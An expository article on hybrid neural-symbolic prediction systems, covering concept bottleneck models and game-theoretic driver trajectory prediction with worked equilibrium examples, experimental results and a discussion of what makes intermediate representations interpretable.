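# Interpretable intermediate representations in hybrid neural and symbolic prediction systems

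## What a hybrid predictor is

A hybrid predictor is a system that makes a prediction in two steps. First, a neural network takes raw data, like a photograph or the recorded paths of several cars, and estimates quantities that have ordinary names, such as whether the bird in the picture has a red wing or how fast each driver wants to go. Then a simpler part, which may be a logical rule, a utility formula, a solver or a small statistical model, computes the prediction from those quantities alone. Researchers have built such systems to identify birds, grade knee x-rays and predict how drivers will merge on a motorway. A common reason they give is that people can read, question and correct the intermediate quantities.

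### Networks without names in the middle

An ordinary neural network goes from input to output without any such stop. It consists of layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer's results are the prediction. The builders start with random weights, run the network on examples with known answers, measure the error, and use an algorithm to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the predictions are often very good.

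Nobody has decided, though, what the numbers between the first and last layers represent. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Some units of the network come to represent one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the example of a unit in ResNet50, an image classifier, that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

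The reason is partly linear algebra. Suppose a network represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1), so that each unit has one meaning. If we rotate that space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, each concept is spread over several units, but the output stays the same as long as no nonlinear function stands between the two. Nonlinear functions push networks only part of the way towards one meaning per unit. Larger parts of a network also mix meanings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports this in attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words.

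### The general form

Write *x* for the input, *c* for the intermediate quantities and *y* for the prediction. A hybrid predictor then has the form

*c* = *g*(*x*),  *y* = *f*(*c*),  and so *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The function *g* is a neural network with learned weights, and *f* is the symbolic step or simple model. The notation comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Other authors swap the letters.

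*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from driving. The network *g* takes a dashcam image and estimates three yes-or-no quantities. For one image, it returns a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise may proceed. If the estimates are independent, the probability that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system predicts "stop" with probability 0.92. A reader can see the three estimates and redo the calculation that follows from them, but can't redo by hand the computation that produced them, because *g* is still an ordinary, opaque network.

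In a hybrid predictor, *x* must affect *y* only through *c*. A network with separate outputs for the concepts and the prediction does not qualify because, as Koh and colleagues point out, changing its concept outputs does not change the prediction. A system with a side channel, a second path from *x* to *y* that bypasses the named quantities, qualifies only in part. Other systems use the rule as a penalty during training and then drop it. Marconato and colleagues describe one such method, the semantic loss, in which the finished network predicts the label directly, without using the rule.

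### Concepts and a linear classifier

In a concept bottleneck model, the intermediate quantities are concepts that a person could tick off on a list. The model first predicts the concepts and then predicts the label from them alone. Koh and colleagues built one for a collection of 11,788 bird photographs covering 200 species. Their *g* was a large image network that estimated 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their *f* was a linear classifier, which gives each species *s* a score

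score(*s*) = *b*(*s*) + *w*(*s*,1)·*c*(1) + … + *w*(*s*,112)·*c*(112)

and predicts the species with the highest one. A large positive weight between "red wing" and some species means that a red wing counts heavily in favour of that species. There are 22,400 such weights, so the classifier is simple in kind without being short.

To turn an ordinary network into such a model, one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept. The part after that layer need not be linear. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten clinical variables as concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and computed the severity of arthritis from them with a small three-layer network. A reader can see the concepts in that model but cannot easily follow the step from concepts to severity. Later designs also relax the rule of one unit per concept. *In Defense of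 Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) sets out a general version in which each concept may occupy several numbers, which leaves room for leakage, meaning information beyond what the concept's label expresses.

The weights of *f* in these models are learned from data, whereas a person supplied the stop rule in the driving example. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) treats both as versions of one design, in which a concept extractor is followed by an inference layer that may be learned or fixed.

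### Preferences and an equilibrium

Another family of hybrid predictors models several agents who react to one another. Here *c* describes what each agent wants, and *f* computes what they will do. This requires three ideas from game theory.

An agent's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that agent, and in the model, each agent tries to maximize it. The parameters of the utility function are the agent's preferences. A best response is an action that maximizes an agent's utility given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions that are all best responses to one another, so no agent gains by changing its own action alone.

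Two drivers, Anna on the slip road and Ben on the motorway, will reach the same gap at the same time. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the driver who waits loses 1 unit of utility to the delay and the other loses nothing. If both wait, each loses 2 to the standoff. If both go, they nearly crash and each loses 10. In each cell, Anna's utility comes first.

| | Ben goes | Ben waits |
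|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes** | −10, −10 | 0, −1 |
| **Anna waits** | −1, 0 | −2, −2 |

If Ben goes, Anna gets −10 by going and −1 by waiting, so her best response is to wait. If Ben waits, she gets 0 by going and −2 by waiting, so her best response is to go. Ben faces the same payoffs. Neither both going nor both waiting is an equilibrium, because in each case either driver would do better by switching alone. The two outcomes in which one driver goes and the other waits are Nash equilibria.

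There is a third equilibrium if the drivers may act at random. Suppose Ben goes with probability *p*. Anna then expects −10*p* from going and −*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = *p* − 2 from waiting. The two are equal when *p* = 2/11, so she has no reason to prefer either action. By symmetry the same holds for Ben, so each driver going with probability 2/11 is an equilibrium. It leads to a near-crash in about 3% of encounters.

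Suppose the neural network now estimates Anna's preferences from the way she approaches, and it assigns her a payoff of −12 for each unit of delay instead of −1, while a near-crash stays at −10. If Ben goes, she gets −10 by going and −12 by waiting; if Ben waits, she gets 0 by going and −24 by waiting. Going is best for her either way, and Ben's best response is to wait, so only one equilibrium is left. The system therefore predicts that Anna merges first. The estimated payoffs explain this prediction by implying that she is in such a hurry that she would rather risk a crash than wait, which may or may not be true of her.

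*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) studies this same choice between going and waiting, with synthetic data and in a traffic simulator. It models each driver's utility as a weighted sum of features such as urgency and near-collision risk. Real drivers, however, choose speeds and positions from a continuous range. For such cases, researchers often use a local Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by a small change to its own action, because it is much easier to compute than a global one. Geiger and Straehle (2020) use local equilibria to predict motorway merges with the trajectory game learner in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*.

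The approach is still in use. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026), a network takes the agents' trajectories, and a map if there is one, and returns the weights of each agent's cost function (a cost is a utility with the sign reversed). Researchers sometimes name such weights only after training. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) learns one weight per driver and interprets it as sensitivity to safety, because low weights mostly go with fast driving and high weights with slow driving. This correlation, found after training, is consistent with that interpretation but also with several others.

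### Two ways to train

Much of the disagreement about hybrid predictors comes from the difference between two ways of supplying the training signal for the intermediate quantities.

One is to label them. Each training example is then a triple (*x*, *c*, *y*): the photograph, the list of attributes and the species. Koh and colleagues compare three versions:

- Independent training fits *g* to predict the labelled concepts from the input, and separately fits *f* to predict the target from the labelled concepts.
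- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the concept values that *g* actually produces, errors included.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the prediction error plus λ times the concept error.

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concept labels. As λ approaches zero, the labels constrain the middle layer less and less, and the model becomes an ordinary network. The labels also let us measure how often *g* is right about each concept on held-out examples. The bird labels were themselves noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled black-winged, whatever its own photograph shows.

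The alternative is to train on the final prediction alone, using pairs (*x*, *y*), so that the only training signal for *g* is whether *f*(*g*(*x*)) is correct. According to Marconato and colleagues, people train most neuro-symbolic predictors (their term for systems that join a neural network to logical rules) this way because annotating every concept is expensive. For preferences, it is almost the only option, because an annotator can't observe how much a delay matters to a driver the way they can observe a wing. Geiger and Straehle therefore train on pairs of past and future trajectories, without preference labels.

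Training of this kind usually requires that a small change in *c* produce a small change in *y*, so that the algorithm can compute which way to shift the weights. Nash equilibria often don't meet this requirement. In the merging game, raising Anna's cost of delay from 1 to 9 leaves the two equilibria without randomness unchanged, and one of them disappears as the cost passes 10. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, avoid this jump by using a quantal response equilibrium, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so agents choose better actions more often but not always. For the games they consider, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs, and their system learns the payoffs from observed actions alone. Abductive learning doesn't require smoothness.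 As Marconato and colleagues describe it, the algorithm searches for concept values that give the right answer under the rule and are closest to those the network currently predicts, then trains the network on them as if they were labels.

Without labels, only a quantity's role in *f* ties its name to its meaning, and sometimes that role isn't enough to tell two quantities apart. For example, the stop rule gives the same answer for a red light as for a pedestrian, so a network that mixes up the two can fit every training example.

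### Explanations after the fact

Researchers can also leave an ordinary network unchanged and try to explain it afterwards. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP estimate which parts of the input most influenced an output. Barez and colleagues consider these methods useful for debugging but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. A probe comes closer to what a bottleneck offers. It is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values to test whether a concept such as "red wing" can be read from them.

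Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict bird attributes from a standard network that had learned to classify species without concept labels. The probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models should do better, since only they were trained to predict those attributes. More importantly, an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network's prediction depends on it. In a bottleneck model, one can test this dependence by changing "red wing" to "no red wing", running *f* again and checking whether the predicted species changes.

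Analyzing a network after it has been trained also has advantages. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which extracts concepts from existing networks, notes that a concept bottleneck model needs a predefined list of concepts and annotations for all of its training data, and that its own method takes much less compute. Barez and colleagues add that when the safety concern is an unforeseen failure, a method that discovers what a network has learned may be more useful than one that needs the concepts up front.

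Marconato and colleagues list interpretability among the benefits of these systems, provided that the concepts mean what people take them to mean. A readable name for an intermediate value may not be enough to make a system easier to understand and check, because a designer can write "cost of delay" next to a number before training begins, and the label will be just as readable if the number turns out to track something else.

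## The case for it: inferring preferences and solving for the equilibrium

Geiger and Straehle built their trajectory game learner at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, with automated driving in mind, and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2021. A self-driving car has to predict what the drivers around it will do, and an engineer has to decide whether those predictions are safe to act on. Neural networks had become good at predicting how several agents move, but they were still hard to use where someone must verify the system and base decisions on it. Geiger and Straehle wanted to build in established knowledge about how agents behave, so that their system would generalise well and its predictions could feed into decisions. They also wanted interpretable latent variables (values inside the model that nobody observes directly), "allowing for verification beyond just testing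 the final output," and a proof that the method was sound.

This approach treats drivers as utility maximisers. Geiger and Straehle consider rationality a useful approximation, though they don't think people are fully rational. If they are right, a few preferences can summarise a long record of speeds and positions in a form that a person can inspect. Preferences may also stay the same when behaviour changes. A driver who wants to go at 30 m/s without crashing still wants both when the car ahead brakes hard, even if no driver in the training data faced that situation.

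### Learning payoffs through a solver

In 2018, Ling and colleagues had already trained a neural network through a game solver to learn payoffs from observed actions. The network estimates these payoffs from features of the situation. They wanted to understand the players' goals as well as predict their actions. For example, knowing what an attacker wants helps someone defending a computer network decide which defences to change.

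They tested the method on games whose parameters they had chosen, so they could compare the learned values with the true ones. The first was rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes that depended on two features. The second was a poker game with four cards and a stacked deck, in which the system had to infer each card's probability from the players' bets. In the third, an attacker chose between two targets while a defender divided five analysts between them, and the system had to learn the targets' values from the defender's choices alone.

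The learned parameters generally got closer to their true values as the data grew. But with only 200 examples of rock-paper-scissors, they could drift away from the true values, and between 2,000 and 5,000 examples, the predicted strategies improved markedly while the parameters did not. Anyone who trains such a system on real people can see only whether the predictions improve, because the true payoffs are unknown.

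In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player has a short list of actions. Merging is different because both drivers lose if they crash, and each chooses from a continuous range of actions. Geiger and Straehle therefore kept the solver inside the network but used a different kind of game.

### From past movement to preferences

The trajectory game learner starts with the recorded paths of all the cars up to the present. The *preference revelation net* turns them into θ, a list of parameters for the drivers' utility functions. In the merging experiments, it is a small network with two hidden layers of 16 and 24 units. Each driver's utility is a sum of penalties over time:

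- a penalty for driving close to another car in the same lane, equal to a weight divided by the gap plus a constant
- squared penalties for distance from the centre of the lane, for sideways speed and for acceleration
- a squared penalty for the difference between the driver's speed and their desired speed
- a penalty for driving past the end of a lane that ends.

Anyone who drives can understand most of these numbers. If the net inferred a desired speed of 90 m/s, an engineer would know something had gone wrong before looking at any predicted trajectories.

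Readers still need the formula to interpret the names. Geiger and Straehle learn one weight on small gaps for all scenes rather than inferring it for each driver. They also found that the method worked best when the penalty for missing the desired speed applied only in the last six time steps of the prediction. "Desired speed" in the fitted model is therefore closer to the speed a driver wants to reach by the end of the prediction window than to the speed they want to keep throughout.

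### Choosing which equilibria to consider

In the earlier example of Anna on the slip road and Ben on the motorway, there may be one local equilibrium in which Anna merges ahead of Ben and another in which she merges behind him. The drivers can settle into either, even if both would have preferred the other equilibrium. The number of local equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of drivers.

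Geiger and Straehle deal with this by dividing the joint trajectories into subspaces. Two joint trajectories belong to the same subspace if, at every moment, each car is in the same lane in both and the cars in each lane are in the same order. For two cars at a slip road, this roughly sorts them by which car goes first and when the merging car changes lane.

The *equilibrium refinement net* takes the past trajectory and picks out the subspaces that look most likely. Game theorists normally refine equilibria with a handwritten criterion, but here the criterion is learned from data. The choice of subspaces is all or nothing, so gradient-based training can't pass a signal through it. Geiger and Straehle instead train this net separately as an ordinary classifier, using the subspace the drivers ended up in as the label for each recorded scene. They then hold it fixed while they train the rest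 of the system.

This makes the refinement net much easier to check than the preference revelation net, which has no labels.

### One function for all the drivers

The *game solver layer* then computes one equilibrium for each chosen subspace. In most games this is hard, because what is best for Anna depends on what Ben does, and the other way round. Geiger and Straehle therefore restrict themselves to what they call common-coupled games, in which the utility of agent *i* has the form

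*u*(*i*) = *C*(everyone's movement) + *O*(*i*)(*i*'s own movement) + *X*(*i*)(the others' movement).

The term *C* is the same for every agent. In the merging model it contains the penalty for small gaps. The own term *O*(*i*) contains the driver's wishes about their own speed, lane position and acceleration. Now add up the common term, once, and all the own terms:

ψ = *C* + *O*(1) + … + *O*(*n*).

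ψ is a potential function, which means that when one agent alone changes its action, ψ changes by exactly as much as that agent's utility. To see why, suppose only Anna changes her speed. Ben's own term stays the same, and so does *X*(Anna), which depends only on Ben. Only *C* and *O*(Anna) change, and both appear in Anna's utility and in ψ.

It follows that a peak of ψ is a local Nash equilibrium. At a peak, no small change in the drivers' actions increases ψ, so neither Anna nor Ben can increase their own utility by making a small change alone. The solver can therefore find a local maximum of a single function, which is a standard problem, instead of working through the back and forth between the drivers.

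For this to work reliably, ψ should have only one maximum. Over the whole space of trajectories it may have several, because when two cars are level, moving either one ahead improves the gap penalty. Once the order is fixed, the gap is one position minus the other, and the penalty becomes concave, meaning that it curves downwards. The squared penalties are also concave. Geiger and Straehle prove that in the merging model ψ is strictly concave on every subspace, so each subspace has exactly one maximum, and standard algorithms are guaranteed to find it.

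The restriction makes the model less realistic. Because all drivers share the same penalty for a small gap, the model can represent a cautious driver only as one whose own wishes are weak relative to that penalty. Geiger and Straehle describe these games as non-cooperative but closer to cooperative than adversarial, which seems reasonable for ordinary traffic but less so for a driver trying to block another.

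### A worked example with two speeds

We can follow the whole calculation by hand if we shrink the game to one speed per driver. Anna is merging ahead of Ben. Her speed is *a*1 and his is *a*2, and they would like to drive at *v*1 and *v*2. Both also want Anna to be faster than Ben by *d*, so that the gap between them opens up. The potential is

ψ = −*w*1(*a*1 − *v*1)² − *w*2(*a*2 − *v*2)² − *k*(*a*1 − *a*2 − *d*)².

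Here *w*1 and *w*2 are the weights on each driver's desired speed, and *k* is the weight on the shared wish. Let all three weights be 1, both desired speeds 30 m/s, and *d* = 3 m/s. At the peak, the slope of ψ is zero in both directions, which gives

2*a*1 − *a*2 = *v*1 + *d* = 33
2*a*2 − *a*1 = *v*2 − *d* = 27.

The solution is *a*1 = 31 and *a*2 = 29. Anna drives slightly faster than she would like, Ben drives slightly slower, and the difference between them is 2 m/s instead of the 3 they wanted.

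This is an equilibrium. Anna loses 1 unit of utility because she is 1 m/s off her desired speed and another because the difference is 1 m/s too small, so her utility is −2. If she slowed to 30, she would be at her desired speed, but the difference would shrink to 1 and her utility would fall to −4. If she sped up to 32, the difference would be perfect, but she would be 2 m/s off her desired speed and her utility would again be −4. Ben is in the same position with the signs reversed. The potential ψ also changes by the same amount as Anna's utility, as it should. When she slows from 31 to 30, her utility falls from −2 to −4 and ψ falls from −3 to −5.

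For any desired speeds, the equilibrium is

*a*1 = (2*v*1 + *v*2 + *d*)/3,  *a*2 = (*v*1 + 2*v*2 − *d*)/3.

Suppose the network now infers that Anna wants to drive at 33 m/s. Her predicted speed rises by 2, to 33, and Ben's rises by 1, to 30, although his own wishes haven't changed. In the model, Ben had been driving 1 m/s below his desired speed to help the gap open, and with Anna at 33 he no longer needs to. Both drivers now have exactly the speeds and the speed difference they want.

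We can read the weights in the same way. If we return Anna's desired speed to 30 but raise *w*1 to 3, the predicted speeds become about 30.4 and 28.7. Anna cares more about her own speed, so Ben ends up three times as far from his desired speed as she does from hers.

An ordinary network might predict the same speeds, and one could change its input to see how the output changes. But it would have no entry for "Anna's desired speed" and no short formula connecting that entry to Ben. This difference illustrates the designers' argument for the approach, though the argument assumes that the 33 is right.

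### How a solver can sit inside a network

To train the preference revelation net, the algorithm needs to know how the equilibrium shifts when the preferences shift. In the small example we can read this off the formula, but for full trajectories there is no formula, only a search for the peak. Geiger and Straehle solve the problem with an implicit layer. An ordinary layer gives its output as an explicit function of its input. An implicit layer instead gives an equation that the output must satisfy, and here the equation is that the slope of ψ with respect to the actions is zero:

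∇ψ(θ, *a*) = 0.

Let *g*(θ) be the equilibrium for the preferences θ. If the preferences change slightly, the equilibrium moves so that the slope is zero again. So the direct effect of the preferences on the slope and the effect of the moving equilibrium on the slope must cancel out:

*HJ* + *J*(∇ψ) = 0,  and therefore  *J* = −*H*⁻¹ *J*(∇ψ).

*J* contains the derivatives of the equilibrium actions with respect to the preferences, which training needs. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of ψ with respect to the actions, and describes how sharply ψ curves at the peak. *J*(∇ψ) contains the derivatives of the slope of ψ with respect to the preferences, with the actions held fixed. The inverse of *H* exists when ψ curves downwards in every direction at the peak.

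In the example with all weights equal to 1, *H* has −4 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. Raising *v*1 by one unit changes the two slopes by 2 and 0. The formula then gives derivatives of 2/3 and 1/3, so a rise of 3 in Anna's desired speed increases the predicted speeds by 2 and 1, as before.

Suppose the model predicted 31 and 29, but the drivers' recorded speeds were 33 and 30. The absolute errors add up to 3. At this point, a small increase in *v*1 reduces that total by the same amount, since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and so does a small increase in *v*2. The algorithm's first step therefore changes the weights of the preference revelation net to raise both. Later steps can separate the two as long as *d* and the weights are fixed, but if training can also adjust *d*, more than one set of preferences fits these speeds.

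Geiger and Straehle's main theorem says that this works whenever the maximum lies inside its subspace. It states that the maximum is then a local Nash equilibrium, that it is unique within the subspace, and that the formula for *J* holds (provided ψ is smooth enough). When the maximum lies on the boundary of a subspace, there are two problems:

- The derivative is often zero there. Imagine a driver on an empty road who wants to go at 35 m/s in a model that allows at most 33. The model predicts 33, and it would predict the same if the driver wanted 34 or 36, so training gets no signal about which is right.
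- The point may not be an equilibrium of the full game. The best trajectory in which Anna goes first might be one in which she is only just first, and a small change that puts her behind Ben might be better still. Geiger and Straehle expect these artificial equilibria to be rare.

They also call the concavity assumption "quite strong" and list relaxing it as future work. The theorem gives the symbolic step a guarantee that ordinary networks lack, but it covers only computing the equilibrium from the preferences. If the preferences are wrong, the solver will correctly solve a game that differs from the real one.

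### From equilibria to a forecast

When several equilibria remain, game theory often can't determine which one people will choose. Geiger and Straehle see this as a gap in the theory and fill it with the *equilibrium weighting net*, which gives each remaining equilibrium a probability. The final output is a short list of joint trajectories with their probabilities, for example 70% for one in which Anna merges first and 30% for one in which she merges second.

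The experiments use a single module for both refinement and weighting. One part of it estimates who will merge first, the other estimates when, and both take the past trajectory directly as input.

This division gives an engineer somewhere to start when a forecast is wrong, whereas an ordinary network gives only the wrong trajectory. Suppose the system predicted that Anna would merge behind Ben at 25 m/s, and she merged ahead of him at 31 m/s. If the module gave "Anna first" a probability of 5%, the error is at least partly in the estimate of the order. If it gave that order a high probability but the trajectory for it still had her driving slowly along the slip road, the engineer would check her inferred desired speed. If that was sensible too, the utility formula may have left out something that mattered to her.

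Geiger and Straehle say they chose local equilibria mainly because they are easier to compute. Local equilibria are arguably a poor model of rational drivers, who ought to consider large changes as well as small ones. But in merging scenes, Geiger and Straehle found that these equilibria match the outcomes people would naturally distinguish, such as which car goes first. This makes the predictions easier to interpret, because each trajectory comes with a description of the kind of outcome it represents.

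### What the experiments measured

Geiger and Straehle tested the system on two sets of drone recordings of German motorways. They used highD, which other researchers had published, and a new set called Highway Eagle Eye (HEE), which has about 12,000 car trajectories from roughly four hours of traffic. They kept only scenes in which one car merged from the slip road, another drove in the nearest lane, and all other cars were too far away to interact with them. That left 25 scenes from highD and 23 from HEE.

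They compared two versions of their system with CS-LSTM and Multiple Futures Prediction (MFP), two neural predictors that have no game-theoretic step and that they considered state of the art at the time. The generic version infers the driver's desired speed directly. The other uses some prior knowledge by inferring how far the desired speed differs from the driver's past speed and keeping that difference within a sensible range. A third version, which they report in the appendix, also clamps the inferred speeds using hand-written rules. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres for the most likely predicted trajectory, first averaged over the seven-second prediction and then at the seventh second.

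| | highD, average | highD, at 7 s | HEE, average | HEE, at 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game learner, generic | 3.6 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Game learner, more prior knowledge | 2.9 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| CS-LSTM | 5.0 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| MFP | 5.2 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The generic version clearly beats both neural predictors on highD but is no better than they are on HEE. On HEE, CS-LSTM has a slightly lower root mean squared error (4.3 against 4.7), a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. The version with more prior knowledge has the lowest average error on both datasets.

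Geiger and Straehle warn that the small data sets limit the significance of the results. They used four-fold cross-validation, so each round trained on about 19 highD scenes and evaluated on about six. They also used the validation error to decide when to stop training, and the paper doesn't mention a separate test set, so the reported errors may be a little too low. With so few examples, a method that assumes from the start that drivers have a desired speed and avoid each other should have an advantage. The results support the claim that built-in principles help when data are scarce, but they don't show whether the advantage would persist with thousands of scenes.

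Training was also slow, because each step requires solving the games again. Geiger and Straehle report that the preference revelation net often began to overfit before the parameters shared by all scenes had been properly learned, a problem they hadn't fully solved.

A second experiment tested whether the learned game could help a car decide what to do. The car on the motorway is now self-driving and has a technical failure near the end of the slip road. It should make an emergency stop without causing the merging car to crash into it. Geiger and Straehle set its desired speed to zero, left the rest of the partly learned game in place and ran the solver. It returned two local equilibria:

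- The self-driving car stops completely, and the other car merges in front of it, touching the end of the slip road as it does so.
- The self-driving car keeps moving slowly, and the other car slows down too and merges behind it.

No car in the data brakes to a standstill, so a predictor that had only learned to continue familiar trajectories would have little basis for predicting this case. Here, changing one named number was enough to describe the new situation. This is probably the best illustration of why one might want a predictor to use preferences as an intermediate step. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one simulated scene, which the authors call a toy scenario, and they judged the two solutions by whether they seemed sensible. The game also doesn't determine which of the two the car should choose.

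The first experiment measured prediction error, and the second looked at two trajectories. Nobody in either experiment tried to understand the system or find its mistakes, so the claim that interpretable latent variables allow better verification rested only on reasoning from the system's design.

### Later systems

More recent work keeps the same basic structure but uses other kinds of equilibrium. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, training looks for the cost weights that make the recorded trajectory most likely, assuming the agents play a feedback Nash equilibrium, in which each agent has a policy for responding to whatever state arises. Geiger and Straehle's drivers each have a single planned trajectory instead.

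The claims about interpretability also vary. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* is the closest to Geiger and Straehle's design. A network proposes the drivers' movements and their weights, and an optimisation layer then improves each driver's response to the others. The paper lists interpretability among its contributions and gives two reasons. The first is that the repeated responses can be understood as steps towards the peak of a single potential function, with a proof that they converge to a Nash equilibrium when the responses are exact and to an approximate one when their errors are bounded. This explains what the algorithm computes but leaves open what the weights measure. The second is that the weights correlate with driving speed in data from two real intersections without traffic lights.

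*Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* uses "interpretable" to describe the features that go into the utility. These are simple functions of when each car will arrive, so there is little doubt about what they measure. The method has to infer how much each driver cares about them. As Ling and colleagues did, the paper begins with a synthetic game in which the true weights are known, and draws the players' actions from an equilibrium of that game. This allows a direct check on the learned weights, under the favourable condition that the simulated players follow the model. In the paper's traffic simulator, drivers behave partly at random.

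The time needed to solve these games grows with roughly the cube of the number of agents. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (Qiu, Ouano and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Its system has two networks in front of the solver. The first infers where each agent is heading, as a point on the ground. The second takes the agent being planned for and scores every other agent between 0 and 1, and the solver ignores those that score below 0.5. This typically makes the game 50 to 75% smaller. A short version of the paper appeared at AAMAS 2026 as *PSN Game*.

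Both outputs, a point on a map and a list of the agents that matter, are easy to read. But Qiu and colleagues argue for the system based on its speed, accuracy and safety, and that is what they test. They train the goal network differently from Geiger and Straehle's preference revelation net. They pick goals at random, let the solver compute how agents with those goals would move, and train the network to recover the goals from the first second of movement. The intermediate quantities therefore have labels, but the labels come from simulated agents that behave exactly as the model assumes.

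Because Qiu and colleagues know the true goals, they can also run the predictor with them and measure how much error the inferred goals add. In simulations with four agents, one version of the system has an average error of 0.18 m with true goals and 0.30 m with inferred goals. With ten agents, the error rises from 0.25 m to 0.48 m. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the readable intermediate quantity, the goals, and in the larger game small mistakes in inferring them nearly double the error. They also tested the system on recordings of real pedestrians, where its average error was about 0.5 m, but they gave it the pedestrians' goals instead of having the network infer them.

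## What counts as interpretability in such a system

Geiger and Straehle call their drivers' preferences interpretable because each one has a clear role in a game, and an engineer can check it separately from the forecast. Other researchers use the word differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that the term covered several distinct ideas and that anyone claiming interpretability should first define it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

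In a variation on the example of Anna and Ben, whether the predictor is interpretable depends on how one defines the term. Anna would still like to drive at 30 m/s, but a lorry is close behind her on the slip road, so she speeds up to 33. Ben drives at the 30 m/s he wants. The utility formula has no term for lorries. The network, trained only on what drivers did, has learned to return a desired speed of 33 for the merging driver in scenes like this. The solver then correctly predicts 33 and 30, even though the speed Anna wants is 30.

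### Steps a person can follow

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no comparable guarantee.

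From the desired speeds onwards, the predictor in the lorry example is simulatable because it has two equations with two unknowns, and decomposable because any driver understands the phrase "desired speed". The full trajectory game learner is harder to simulate because it predicts seven seconds of movement and has to search for the equilibrium. Lipton notes that a model's size can differ greatly from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree may be huge, for example, although each prediction follows one short path through it. The game learner has a short formula but needs a long calculation. A person would struggle to find the equilibrium by hand but could spot-check it by changing one car's movement slightly and seeing whether its driver's utility rises.

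The step from past trajectories to desired speeds is much less transparent. The preference revelation net is small enough for a person to simulate with a calculator, but they could do so without understanding it, because none of its weights has an intuitive meaning. Geiger and Straehle's theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium in each subspace for given preferences, but training could still arrive at different preferences each time, so the theorem doesn't provide algorithmic transparency either.

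In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that no single definition of interpretability can suit every field. Usually, though, designers make a model interpretable by restricting its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys domain knowledge, such as a law of physics. The assumption that drivers maximise utility is one such restriction.

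In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the general problem as minimising prediction error plus *C* times a penalty for being hard to interpret, where *C* sets how much accuracy the designer would give up. They often prefer fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, to partially interpretable ones. By that standard, the network at the front makes a hybrid predictor only partially interpretable. The simple part can also be too long to keep in mind. Rudin cites the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, whereas Koh and colleagues' bird classifier adds up 112 terms for each species.

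An engineer who reads "desired speed: 33" can follow every later step and still not find out about the lorry. Lipton gives a medical example of the same weakness. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy, but it is equally easy to read either way. Rudin and her colleagues claim that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, not that it deserves trust. To decide, however, the engineer would need to know what the 33 stands for.

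### Labels that carry nothing extra

Several researchers who study concept bottleneck models require that a named quantity carry only the information its name expresses. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement sensors, with "increased tremors" as one of its concepts. If the predicted probability of tremors also carries other information from the sensors, it can be a strong sign of Parkinson's even when tremors and the disease don't go together in the data. A doctor who assumes it reflects only tremors could wrongly conclude that they do.

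Mahinpei and colleagues test for this by measuring the purity of each unit. They take concepts that are independent of one another and try to predict every concept from every unit. They score the predictions by AUC, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A pure unit scores close to 1 for its own concept and close to 0.5 for the others.

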